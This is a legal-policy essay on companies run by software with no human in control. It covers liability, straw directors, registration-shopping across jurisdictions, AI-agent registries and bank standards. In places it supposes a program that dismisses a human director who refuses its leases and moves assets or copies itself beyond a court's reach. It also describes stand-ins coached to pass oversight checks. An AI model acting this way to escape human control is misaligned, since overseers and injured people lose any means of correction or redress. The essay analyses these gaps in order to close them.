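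Comparative fault leaves a larger gap. The developer of the AI model that Kestrel uses cannot defend itself by blaming the AI, but it can blame Kestrel, because Kestrel is a legal person. Suppose a jury awards an injured visitor $100,000 for medical bills and $200,000 for pain and suffering, and assigns 20 percent of the fault to the developer for negligence and 80 percent to Kestrel. Under a California rule from 1986, the developer can be required to pay all of the medical bills but only its own share of the rest, which is $40,000. The visitor must collect the other $160,000 from Kestrel. Chesterman warns that legal personhood for AI would let humans hide behind "synthetic fronts", and an empty company could shield them in the same way.

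How much care developers owe the public is still unsettled. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, claiming that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The outcome may show how far a developer is liable for software that other people deploy. *Law at the Speed of AI* also describes strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, as an open question for whoever deploys an AI agent. Strict liability would help little here if the court decided that Kestrel was the deployer.

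The firm that hosts the program is unlikely to have to compensate victims, because a landlord or cloud provider usually isn't liable for a customer's wrongs if it didn't know about them. A court could more usefully order the firm to switch off the server to stop the harm.

### Whether assets can move faster than courts act

Arbel and colleagues point out that software needs computing power. Someone who trusts the courts would add that the computers sit in buildings whose owners obey judges, so a court can take away everything the program uses. On this view, it matters little that nobody at Kestrel can go to prison.

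*Law at the Speed of AI* takes the opposing view, arguing that courts are too slow and too poorly connected to digital systems to govern agents that act in seconds. The CFTC needed almost nine months to get a judgment against a defendant that never appeared, and the Tornado Cash users waited more than two years for the appeals court to rule. The paper also cites Anthropic research from October 2026 that found AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, shutting down one host might only move the program to another computer.

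Courts can act faster than those cases suggest. A judge can freeze a company's bank account within a day or so, before the company hears about the case, if there is good evidence that the money is about to disappear. But court orders may be put on hold during an appeal. Baker McKenzie describes this happening to an order that an AI browser agent stay out of password-protected parts of an online marketplace.

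The type of asset probably matters more than how quickly a judge acts. Suppose Kestrel has $50,000 in machines, $60,000 in a bank and $30,000 in bitcoin. An early freeze would catch the machines and the bank balance, almost four fifths of the total, but the program could move the bitcoin in minutes. Bayern's backup service rents its disk space and might own nothing but bitcoin, so a judge who acted just as quickly might find nothing to freeze.

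## Requiring a human director, and people who lend their names

A judge can more easily stop Kestrel's program if a human holds office in the company. The simplest remedy for an algorithm-controlled entity is therefore to require a human director. Britain, Germany and Switzerland already require one for ordinary companies, and American law requires one for corporations but not for LLCs. Such rules are known to be weak, since people have long sold the use of their names to companies they do not run.

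### The American split between corporations and LLCs

Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, and so does the Model Business Corporation Act, which many other states follow. Under the model act, a board consists of "one or more individuals", and officers must be individuals too. Partnership law is as permissive as LLC law and lets a company be a partner.

In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (2025), Robert Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, defends this split and would use it to decide where AI may manage a business. He observes that nobody would find a partnership between Microsoft and Facebook strange, but that a Microsoft board made up of Google, Amazon and Tesla would unsettle people.

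The rule for corporations has exceptions. Under the model act, shareholders can agree to do without a board. Delaware lets the shareholders of a "close corporation", a form meant for companies with few owners, run the business themselves, and a shareholder can be another company. Delaware's statute also puts a board in charge of every corporation "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the company's certificate. LoPucki relied on those words when he formed BA 230 Corporation with an LLC in place of a board.

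Rhee thinks LoPucki misread them. In his view, a certificate may limit the board's powers but may not replace the board, because otherwise one sentence in the certificate would defeat the requirement for human directors. Delaware's courts have not decided the point. Rhee's reading makes better sense of the statute as a whole, but it would not prevent software from controlling a corporation. Kestrel Vending LLC could own all the shares of a Delaware close corporation and manage it as the shareholder, with no human director.

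### Rhee's case for AI managers in private firms

Rhee proposes letting the law treat a future AI with self-awareness, a will of its own and general intelligence as a person that can hold a manager's post. Human managers expect pay, and some favour themselves at the owners' expense. He expects an AI with no use for wealth to do neither, leaving more of the profit for the owners. He also expects it to follow a manager's legal duties well, since the core rules are fairly simple and people usually break them out of greed, carelessness or divided loyalty.

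Rhee would nevertheless keep AI off corporate boards. Nearly all the largest businesses are corporations, and their directors sometimes face decisions that are as much moral as commercial. In 1982, Johnson & Johnson recalled all its Tylenol at great cost after someone poisoned some of it. Ford had earlier weighed the cost of making its Pinto safer against the cost of the deaths it caused. Rhee wants people with a conscience to make such decisions, and wants the public to know who they are, as it did after the fraud at Enron. Private partnerships and LLCs are mostly smaller, and their owners have more freedom to set their own terms by contract.

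Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, would instead let any corporation appoint AI directors alongside human ones. Daeenabi regards many of the reasons for the human-director rule as historical and finds the rule hard to reconcile with freedom of contract. Rhee answers the historical point well by noting that the uniform partnership law of 1914 already let companies be partners, so lawmakers of that period did not simply assume that every businessperson was human. Freedom of contract is also a weak argument where the harm falls on outsiders, who never agreed to the choice of director.

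The more serious difficulty for Rhee is the rule that lets one company manage another. The rule works partly because courts can hold the people behind the managing company liable. In *In re USACafes* (1991), investors in a partnership complained that a corporation managing it had sold the partnership's assets too cheaply after the corporation's directors took side payments from the buyer. The Delaware court let the investors sue those directors personally, although only the corporation was formally in charge. Later decisions extended the principle to LLCs. Rhee accepts that this safeguard would fail with an AI manager, since there would be no human to hold liable, and he relies on the AI's own good conduct instead.

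The line he draws also depends on legal form, though his reasons for it concern size. Bloomberg L.P., the financial data company, is a private partnership, so an AI could manage it under his rule, while an incorporated family bakery would need a human board. Hong Kong comes closer to a line based on public importance. It bars companies from the boards of public companies but lets them join the board of a private company that also has a human director. Neither line would do much to prevent the crimes LoPucki fears, because a small private LLC is enough to launder money.

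Rhee, however, calls ownerless companies irrational for any business that seeks a profit, because nobody could claim the wealth they made, and he suspects that anyone who forms one wants to commit crimes or escape liability. (Bayern's philanthropist, who wants to give money away, is an exception.) His conditions for AI managers include federal registration, enough capital to justify limited liability, and rules for removing the manager. In a later chapter, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (2026), he relies more on the owners, who should monitor the AI, approve specific matters and keep the power to remove it. The risk of liability to outsiders should give them a reason to do so, but Kestrel has no owner.

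### Directors who only lend their names

A company can satisfy a human-director rule with a straw director, who lends her name while someone or something else makes the decisions. People have long sold their names this way. In *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999), an English court dealt with a resident of Sark, a tiny island in the English Channel, who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies. If he had worked 2,000 hours a year, he could have given each company about an hour and a half a year. In 2012 the *Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported that 28 people were directors of more than 21,500 companies between them.

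Many of these people were nominees, meaning directors who act for somebody else. A nominee can be honest. For example, an investor may put an employee on a company's board, and that employee may read the papers and argue with her colleagues. She becomes a straw director only when she no longer makes any decisions.

Requiring a named human director may add little, as a case in New Zealand shows. In December 2009, the Thai authorities seized a plane in Bangkok carrying about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons. SP Trading Ltd, a company registered in Auckland, had leased the plane. The company's only director worked at a fast-food restaurant in Auckland. Officials worried that foreign criminals were exploiting New Zealand's good name and its cheap, quick registration. Since 2015, every New Zealand company has needed at least one director who lives in New Zealand, or who lives in Australia and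 is a director of an Australian company.

The rule requiring a local director was meant to put someone within reach of the authorities. This helps investigators, who can question the director about who hired her. But SP Trading already had a director living in Auckland, so the rule would not have stopped it from registering.

Singapore has long required companies to have a locally resident director, and an industry grew up to supply them to foreign owners. Singapore tightened its rules after police uncovered a money-laundering scheme in 2023 involving about S$3 billion in assets. Since June 2025, a person may serve as a nominee director as a business only if a registered firm arranges the appointment and finds her fit to serve. Companies must also tell the registrar which directors are nominees and whom they act for. If Kestrel LLC owned a Singapore company, the nominee could truthfully name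 Kestrel, and the registrar would learn that she acted for an American LLC but not that no person was behind it.

### Courts and the director who signs without deciding

Courts have repeatedly rejected the excuse that a director was only a figurehead. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered the case of a widow who sat on the board of a family reinsurance firm while her sons took its clients' money. She never read the accounts. The court said that a director "is not an ornament" and held her responsible for losses of more than $10 million.

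A straw director can also go to prison. In *Abdul Ghani bin Tahir v Public Prosecutor* (2017), the Singapore High Court upheld the conviction and jail sentence of an accountant who had served as local director for foreign clients. Criminals had passed stolen money through the bank account of one company, which he had not supervised at all. His neglect had allowed the laundering to happen, so the prosecution did not have to show that he took part in it.

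Private agreements can weaken this threat. The directors of the Weavering Macro fund in the Cayman Islands were the fund manager's brother and stepfather, who signed what he put before them. A trial judge ordered them to pay $111 million in 2011. The Court of Appeal reversed the order in 2015 because the fund's rules excused the directors from liability for anything except wilful neglect or default, and the court found their negligence was not wilful. If Marta could put the same clause into the rules of every company her program used, the directors of those companies would have much less to fear.

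These cases also depended on somebody discovering the losses. A liquidator sued in *Weavering* and a bankruptcy trustee in *Francis*, each after the business had failed. While Kestrel pays its bills, nobody has a similar reason to examine what its director does.

### What the law can add

Identity checks do little to stop real people from selling their names, but limiting how many directorships each person can hold does more. India generally allows one person to be a director of no more than 20 companies, and Ireland's general limit is 25. Under India's limit, the five thousand companies in Hoel and Aguirre's Marshall Islands scenario would need at least 250 directors. Finding that many willing people is possible, but any of them might talk to the police, and the recruiter would leave evidence.

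Personal liability raises the amount a stand-in should charge for the use of their name. Suppose a stand-in faces a 5 percent chance of prison and, like Gail in the earlier example, would give up $600,000 to avoid prison. She should demand at least $30,000 for the risk, which is most of Kestrel's original $40,000. A profitable criminal network could pay that, but it might not have to, because a person who doesn't understand the risk may sign for a few hundred dollars. Stricter liability can therefore drive out careful people and leave stand-ins who are poor, desperate or badly informed, and who have little money to compensate a victim.

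Article 20 of a draft by Argentina's government, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, would forbid anyone to act in a company as a hidden member, an apparent member or a *presta nombre*, a person who lends their name. Under article 21, all three would be liable without limit for what the company cannot pay, so a creditor could pursue both the person on the register and the hidden member.

However, these articles are in the part of the draft on members, so they do not clearly cover a director who lends her name. They are also hard to apply to software. Iris, who took $500 to join Kestrel, is a member in her own right, and once Marta has gone there is no hidden human behind her. A court might still call Iris a *presta nombre*, but it would have to decide whether a person can lend her name to a program. Article 3 may be more useful against directors, because a court that disregards a company's separate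 personality can shift liability to anyone who made the misuse possible in bad faith, whatever their post.

Other countries apply directors' duties to whoever really makes the decisions, whatever their title. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that an "officer" under Australian company law includes a person who takes part in the company's decisions or can significantly affect its finances. If Marta secretly went on directing the program, she would owe an officer's duties even if only Priya's name were on file. This rule works well against the usual straw director, who hides a human, but if Marta has really left, Priya is the only person it can apply to.

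### When a human's control is real

Relying on software does not by itself make someone a straw director. Langenbucher notes in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (2024) that the law expects directors to be careful, well informed and free of conflicts of interest, but encourages them to delegate many decisions. A director who lets a program choose the sites for vending machines may be doing her job well, but she needs to understand roughly how it chooses, see the results, and be able to change or stop the program.

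Priya's position at Kestrel Ltd fails this test even if she is intelligent and honest, because the program can have her dismissed for refusing a lease. To give her real control, a statute would have to let her refuse without losing the post, at least until another human had reviewed the dispute. It would also have to give her the means to stop the program, such as control of the company's bank account and signing keys, because otherwise the leases could continue after she ordered a halt.

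The director also needs enough time to review what the program does. If it signs 200 contracts a day and she spends three minutes on each, reading them all takes ten hours a day. She could sensibly review only the largest contracts and a random sample of the rest, with a spending limit the program cannot raise without her. A regulator could check whether the arrangement works by asking her to explain recent decisions and to suspend the program for an hour while officials watch.

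Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have a human with real control, and they also propose a national registry that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor. But according to Markovic, they concede that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. A registry would expose someone who supervised ten thousand agents, but not someone paid to supervise one. Even the regulator's test could miss a paid stand-in, who could learn to answer the questions and work the switch but still approve whatever the program proposed once the officials had left.

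## Whether one state can close the gap when companies can move

Even if a country wrote a rule on human control that a well-coached stand-in could not satisfy, the rule might not apply to Kestrel Vending, because Marta could form the company somewhere else. Bayern once wrote that legislatures that dislike memberless companies "can easily amend the LLC acts". LoPucki replies that most founders would then form their companies under another government's law.

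### What governments earn from registrations

In charter competition, states and countries compete to attract company registrations by offering favourable law. Delaware is the most successful American competitor. According to Spotlight Delaware, taxes and fees on companies with their legal home there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Most of these companies operate elsewhere, so if Delaware loosens its rules, it keeps the fees while people in other states bear most of any harm.

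Small places have even more to gain per resident. If five thousand companies each paid $1,000 a year, the $5 million would come to about $5 for each resident of Delaware and about $120 for each resident of the Marshall Islands.

Many American scholars approve of competition between states for company registrations. In 1993 Roberta Romano of Yale called it the "genius of American corporate law", because states that want the revenue must pay attention to what investors want. This defence doesn't apply well to Kestrel, because it has no investors and the hospital visitors who ate its out-of-date sandwiches had no say in where it registered.

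### How Kestrel could change its home

Suppose Marta forms Kestrel in a state that later requires every LLC to have a human who can overrule its software. LoPucki describes four ways for a company to leave, none of which requires it to move any machines:

- **Sale of assets.** Kestrel forms a new company elsewhere, transfers everything to it and dissolves.
- **Merger.** Kestrel forms the new company and merges into it.
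- **Conversion.** Kestrel files papers that turn it into a company of the new state. In law it is still the same company.
- **Domestication.** Delaware and Nevada let a company from outside the United States register with them while it also continues to exist under its home law. If the home country turns hostile, the company can drop that registration and keep the American one.

Conversion would suit Kestrel best, because the hospital lease would usually continue and the company could generally keep its tax number, whereas a new company would need a human to apply for one. But statutes normally require the members to approve a merger or conversion. If Kestrel had no members, its operating agreement would have to provide another way to approve the move, and a court might not accept that method. Kestrel and Plover would avoid this problem because each is the other's only member and could give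 the approval.

LoPucki checked whether companies could move in and out of eight foreign jurisdictions. Six allowed both by at least one route, while Japan and China allowed neither. He infers that most of the world probably permits such moves. The sample is small, and for one jurisdiction, the Ras Al Khaimah free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates, he relied mainly on the lack of a prohibition. But his argument requires only that a few jurisdictions let companies move in and out.

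Once Kestrel has moved, the internal affairs doctrine leads other states to accept its new home's rules on whether it needs members and what it must disclose about them. Illinois, for example, may not refuse to let an outside corporation do business there merely because its home state has different rules on internal organisation. One American state also cannot dissolve another's company. The power to dissolve Kestrel, which *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* relies on, therefore belongs to the government of its new home, which also collects its fees.

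LoPucki concludes that rules against algorithm-controlled entities could not work until "substantially all jurisdictions" adopted them.

### Whether competition really removes restrictions

LoPucki (2019), in *Corporate Charter Competition*, argues that the American system can produce only deregulation. He reports on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that states competing with Delaware hold 19 percent of the market for public companies, more than double most earlier estimates, although many scholars think Delaware has no serious rivals. He also thinks Delaware could lose its lead if shareholder disputes move from its courts to private arbitration. The study covers only public companies, which have human directors and voting shareholders, so it is indirect evidence about an LLC that has neither.

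Recent departures from Delaware partly fit his theory, since companies left and the state then loosened its rules. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package of about $56 billion at Tesla. That June, Tesla's shareholders voted to convert it into a Texas corporation. SpaceX also moved to Texas, and Dropbox moved to Nevada. In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a company's controlling owner, and two months later Texas let companies restrict some shareholder lawsuits. But the dispute was about how far shareholders could sue insiders, and none of these companies moved to avoid having a human in charge.

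The two bids in 2026 to host AI-run companies are more relevant. In April the investor Mark Cuban posted that some American state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to the state's AI programme. In June the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a meeting that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware.

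Argentina made a broader offer. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) summarises a newspaper article in which President Milei promised unregulated AI, competitive taxes and companies with no need for human shareholders. A company would have to disclose its ultimate owners, but its shareholders could choose which corporate governance law applied. The company could therefore use another country's governance rules without moving its registration.

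Delaware and Argentina clearly want the business, but their bills include more safeguards than LoPucki's theory would suggest. Delaware's draft requires more of an AI company's owner than the state requires of an ordinary LLC's owner. Argentina's government promised to add a responsible person after critics objected. Wyoming, which competes hard for LLCs, stopped letting software be the sole manager of a DAO company after only a year. Legislators also answer to voters, who may dislike companies with nobody in charge.

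The theory is better at explaining why legislatures leave some laws unchanged. Bayern published his argument in 2014, and the uniform act still contains the wording he relies on. Removing that wording would bring a state no revenue and might make the state look unfriendly to business.

### What happened in Europe after *Centros*

Many European countries used to follow the real seat doctrine, which requires a company to incorporate where its head office is. A court could treat a company that broke this rule as unincorporated, so its owners might be liable for its debts. A court that applied the doctrine to Kestrel would find no owners to hold liable, but Kestrel might lose the legal personality it needs to own machines.

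The European Court of Justice weakened the doctrine in *Centros* (1999). A Danish couple had formed a company in England, where it did no business, and wanted to run it from Denmark, avoiding Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The court held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's Danish branch. In *Überseering* (2002), it made Germany recognise a Dutch company that German law treated as having moved its head office to Germany. *VALE* (2012) extended the protection to companies that convert from one member state's law to another's.

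Shortly after the early rulings, more than 10 percent of new companies in Germany were British limited companies, according to research that LoPucki cites. In 2008 Germany introduced a version of its GmbH that a founder can start with one euro. This is good evidence that small private companies will register abroad to avoid a rule, and that their home country may then relax it.

The rulings left governments some power. *Centros* allowed measures against fraud, and in *Kornhaas v Dithmar* (2015) the court let Germany hold the director of an English company liable for payments she made after it became insolvent. The right to move also depends on EU membership or a treaty. Since Britain left the EU, German law has generally treated British companies run from Germany as partnerships or sole traders, whose owners are liable for their debts. A government can therefore stop recognising another country's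 companies when no treaty prevents it.

However, one country's refusal to recognize a foreign company may not keep it out. LoPucki points out that a company from a country without a treaty could first move its registration to a country that has one. He thinks a 1954 treaty probably gives Delaware companies much the same rights in Germany as EU companies have. A Marshall Islands company might therefore be able to enter Germany by first moving its registration to Delaware.

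### Laws that deny AI personhood

Four states have enacted laws against AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and lists others in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Many of these bills are only partly about AI. Washington's was a response to a local vote that gave a river legal rights, and it also covered weather and astronomical objects.

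These laws prevent a program from being a legal person, but Bayern's method does not require it to be one. *Idaho Legislation* says that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood" but preserves the status of corporations and other business entities that Idaho already recognised. If Marta formed Kestrel in Idaho, the legal person would be an LLC, a form that Idaho recognised long before 2022.

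The Tennessee law shows how easily the two issues get confused. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. But according to FastDemocracy's summary, the law only excludes AI, software and machines from the state code's definition of a "person". This might stop a program from holding an office reserved for persons, but an operating agreement could still direct an LLC to do whatever the program decides. The law amends Tennessee's general definitions, so it appears to leave in place the state's 2022 statute on companies whose members let software manage them.

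According to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*, Ohio's bill would also deny AI systems legal rights as a spouse, manager or property owner, but Kestrel's program has no formal title and owns no property. To cover Kestrel, a legislature would have to regulate the company, for example by requiring that a human always have the legal power to overrule its software.

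### A responsible human wherever a company operates

Hoel and Aguirre's demand for a human with real control would regulate the company itself. According to Markovic, it would cover every company "chartered or operating" in a place. If Ohio's rule covered only companies formed in the state, Marta couldn't leave Kestrel without a human in charge, but she could avoid the rule by registering elsewhere. Kestrel would still be covered after moving to Nevada if the rule applied to every company operating in Ohio, because its machines would still be in Ohio hospitals.

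Any American state could adopt the rule for its own companies. Applying it to companies formed elsewhere would be harder, and Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far a government could go in restricting them. Congress could avoid much of the difficulty by setting a national rule. Simmons (2021) notes in *The Federal Option* that the federal government has the power to charter corporations and override Delaware, but has not adopted a federal chartering law in more than 200 years of debate.

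Congress was able to pass a national ownership-reporting law even though states compete for charters. LoPucki cited a forecast that gave an earlier version of the bill a 1 percent chance of passing. But the Treasury has since exempted American companies, which may leave little of the law in effect. If Congress required companies to have a human in control, it would do better not to let officials exempt whole classes of companies.

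An entity could still pay a stand-in, which is the main way around any rule of this kind. Investigators told the World Bank that front men usually confess when the police come to see them. That helps the police when there is a criminal behind the front man. Kestrel's stand-in could confess only that Marta left years ago and that a program has made the decisions ever since. This would expose the breach and might justify closing the company, but it would not give the police anyone else to arrest.

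### A register of AI agents

Hoel and Aguirre propose a national registry that would give each AI agent an identity number, like a car's licence plate. It would help with a different problem, when a victim or regulator knows what a program did but not who was running it. A national government could create the registry and require banks, cloud providers and online marketplaces to refuse agents without a number.

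Those refusals would matter more than the registry. A police officer can see that a car has no plate, but a supplier that receives an order by email may not know that an AI agent sent it. A founder could also run a downloadable model on her own computer or a server abroad and hire someone to place the orders. Someone would then have to investigate the company to discover the program.

The registry would also need a rule on whether each short-lived copy of a program gets its own number. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose avoids this question, which makes it more practical for contracts and debts. A registry is more useful for tracing software that acts without a company.

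Marta's departure would also make the registry inaccurate if she had registered as the program's supervisor. The supervisor would therefore have to renew the entry regularly, perhaps every six months, and host companies would have to suspend any agent whose entry had lapsed.

### New standards for banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It also publishes lists of countries with weak controls, whose banks and companies may face extra checks abroad. Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre suggest using updated FATF standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

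Such a standard could require banks to refuse any company that cannot name a human with the legal power to overrule its software, and to ask again every year in case a founder opens an account and then leaves. Because many countries try to follow FATF standards, Kestrel could not easily avoid the check by moving from Ohio to the Marshall Islands.

Only individual countries can make the FATF standard law, though, and some delay for years. The United States had agreed to the standard that authorities should be able to find out who owns a company, but in 2016 FATF described US measures against the misuse of companies as inadequate. LoPucki thinks tracing money effectively would also require governments to cooperate automatically and in real time, which would mean changing treaties.

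The standard would also share the limits of existing bank checks, since an entity could still use cryptocurrency or someone else's account.

### Market access as the stronger lever

LoPucki accepts that a government can seize an outside company's local assets and make it follow local rules as a condition of doing business, but he observes that governments have mostly chosen not to. American states usually ask outside companies only to identify themselves, name a registered agent and pay a fee. His argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about politics than as a claim about what governments can legally do.

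A country's power to apply its ban to foreign companies could change the incentives considerably. Suppose there are ten countries with markets of equal size, and nine ban algorithm-controlled entities. If the nine apply the ban only to companies formed under their own law, Kestrel can register in the tenth and sell in all ten. If they apply it to every company that does business with their residents, the same registration gives Kestrel lawful access to only one market. The tenth country can still sell registrations, but they are worth much less.

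Some laws already regulate companies formed elsewhere to a limited extent. California applies parts of its corporation law to outside corporations that are mainly Californian, and Japan bars a foreign company from continuous business there if its head office or main purpose is in Japan. LoPucki doubts that such rules would constrain software, since they mostly concern shareholders and directors, who would follow the program anyway. He is right about California's rule, but Japan's restricts the business itself. A legislature could similarly prohibit companies with no human in control from doing continuous business in its territory.

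American states have some room to apply a rule on human control to companies formed elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pigs were in other states. A state may not discriminate against interstate commerce, so the rule would be safest if it treated local and outside companies alike. Opponents could still argue that it interferes with another state's control over its own companies. Within the EU, *Centros* and later cases would make it hard for Germany, acting alone, to impose such a rule on a company from another member state. The EU could adopt the rule for all its members.

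The condition also needs a penalty strong enough to affect a company run by software. Under the uniform act, an outside LLC that fails to register usually cannot sue in the state's courts until it does, but its contracts remain valid. Kestrel might lose the chance to collect $2,400 from the gym but otherwise operate as before. A stricter law could let officials remove its machines, or fine a hospital that signed a lease without checking for a certificate of human control. Such checks would burden every honest company too, so a legislature might require them only for large contracts or dangerous businesses.

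Controlling market access works best against companies that depend on things that cannot easily move. Kestrel needs hospital lobbies, food deliveries and people to refill its machines, and a state can regulate all of them wherever Kestrel is registered. Bayern's backup service needs only disk space and customers with cryptocurrency. The uniform act doesn't require an outside company to register if it only does interstate business, so a state would first have to widen the registration requirement. To reach the backup service in practice, the state would also have to regulate the firms that rent out the disk space, and some may be abroad.
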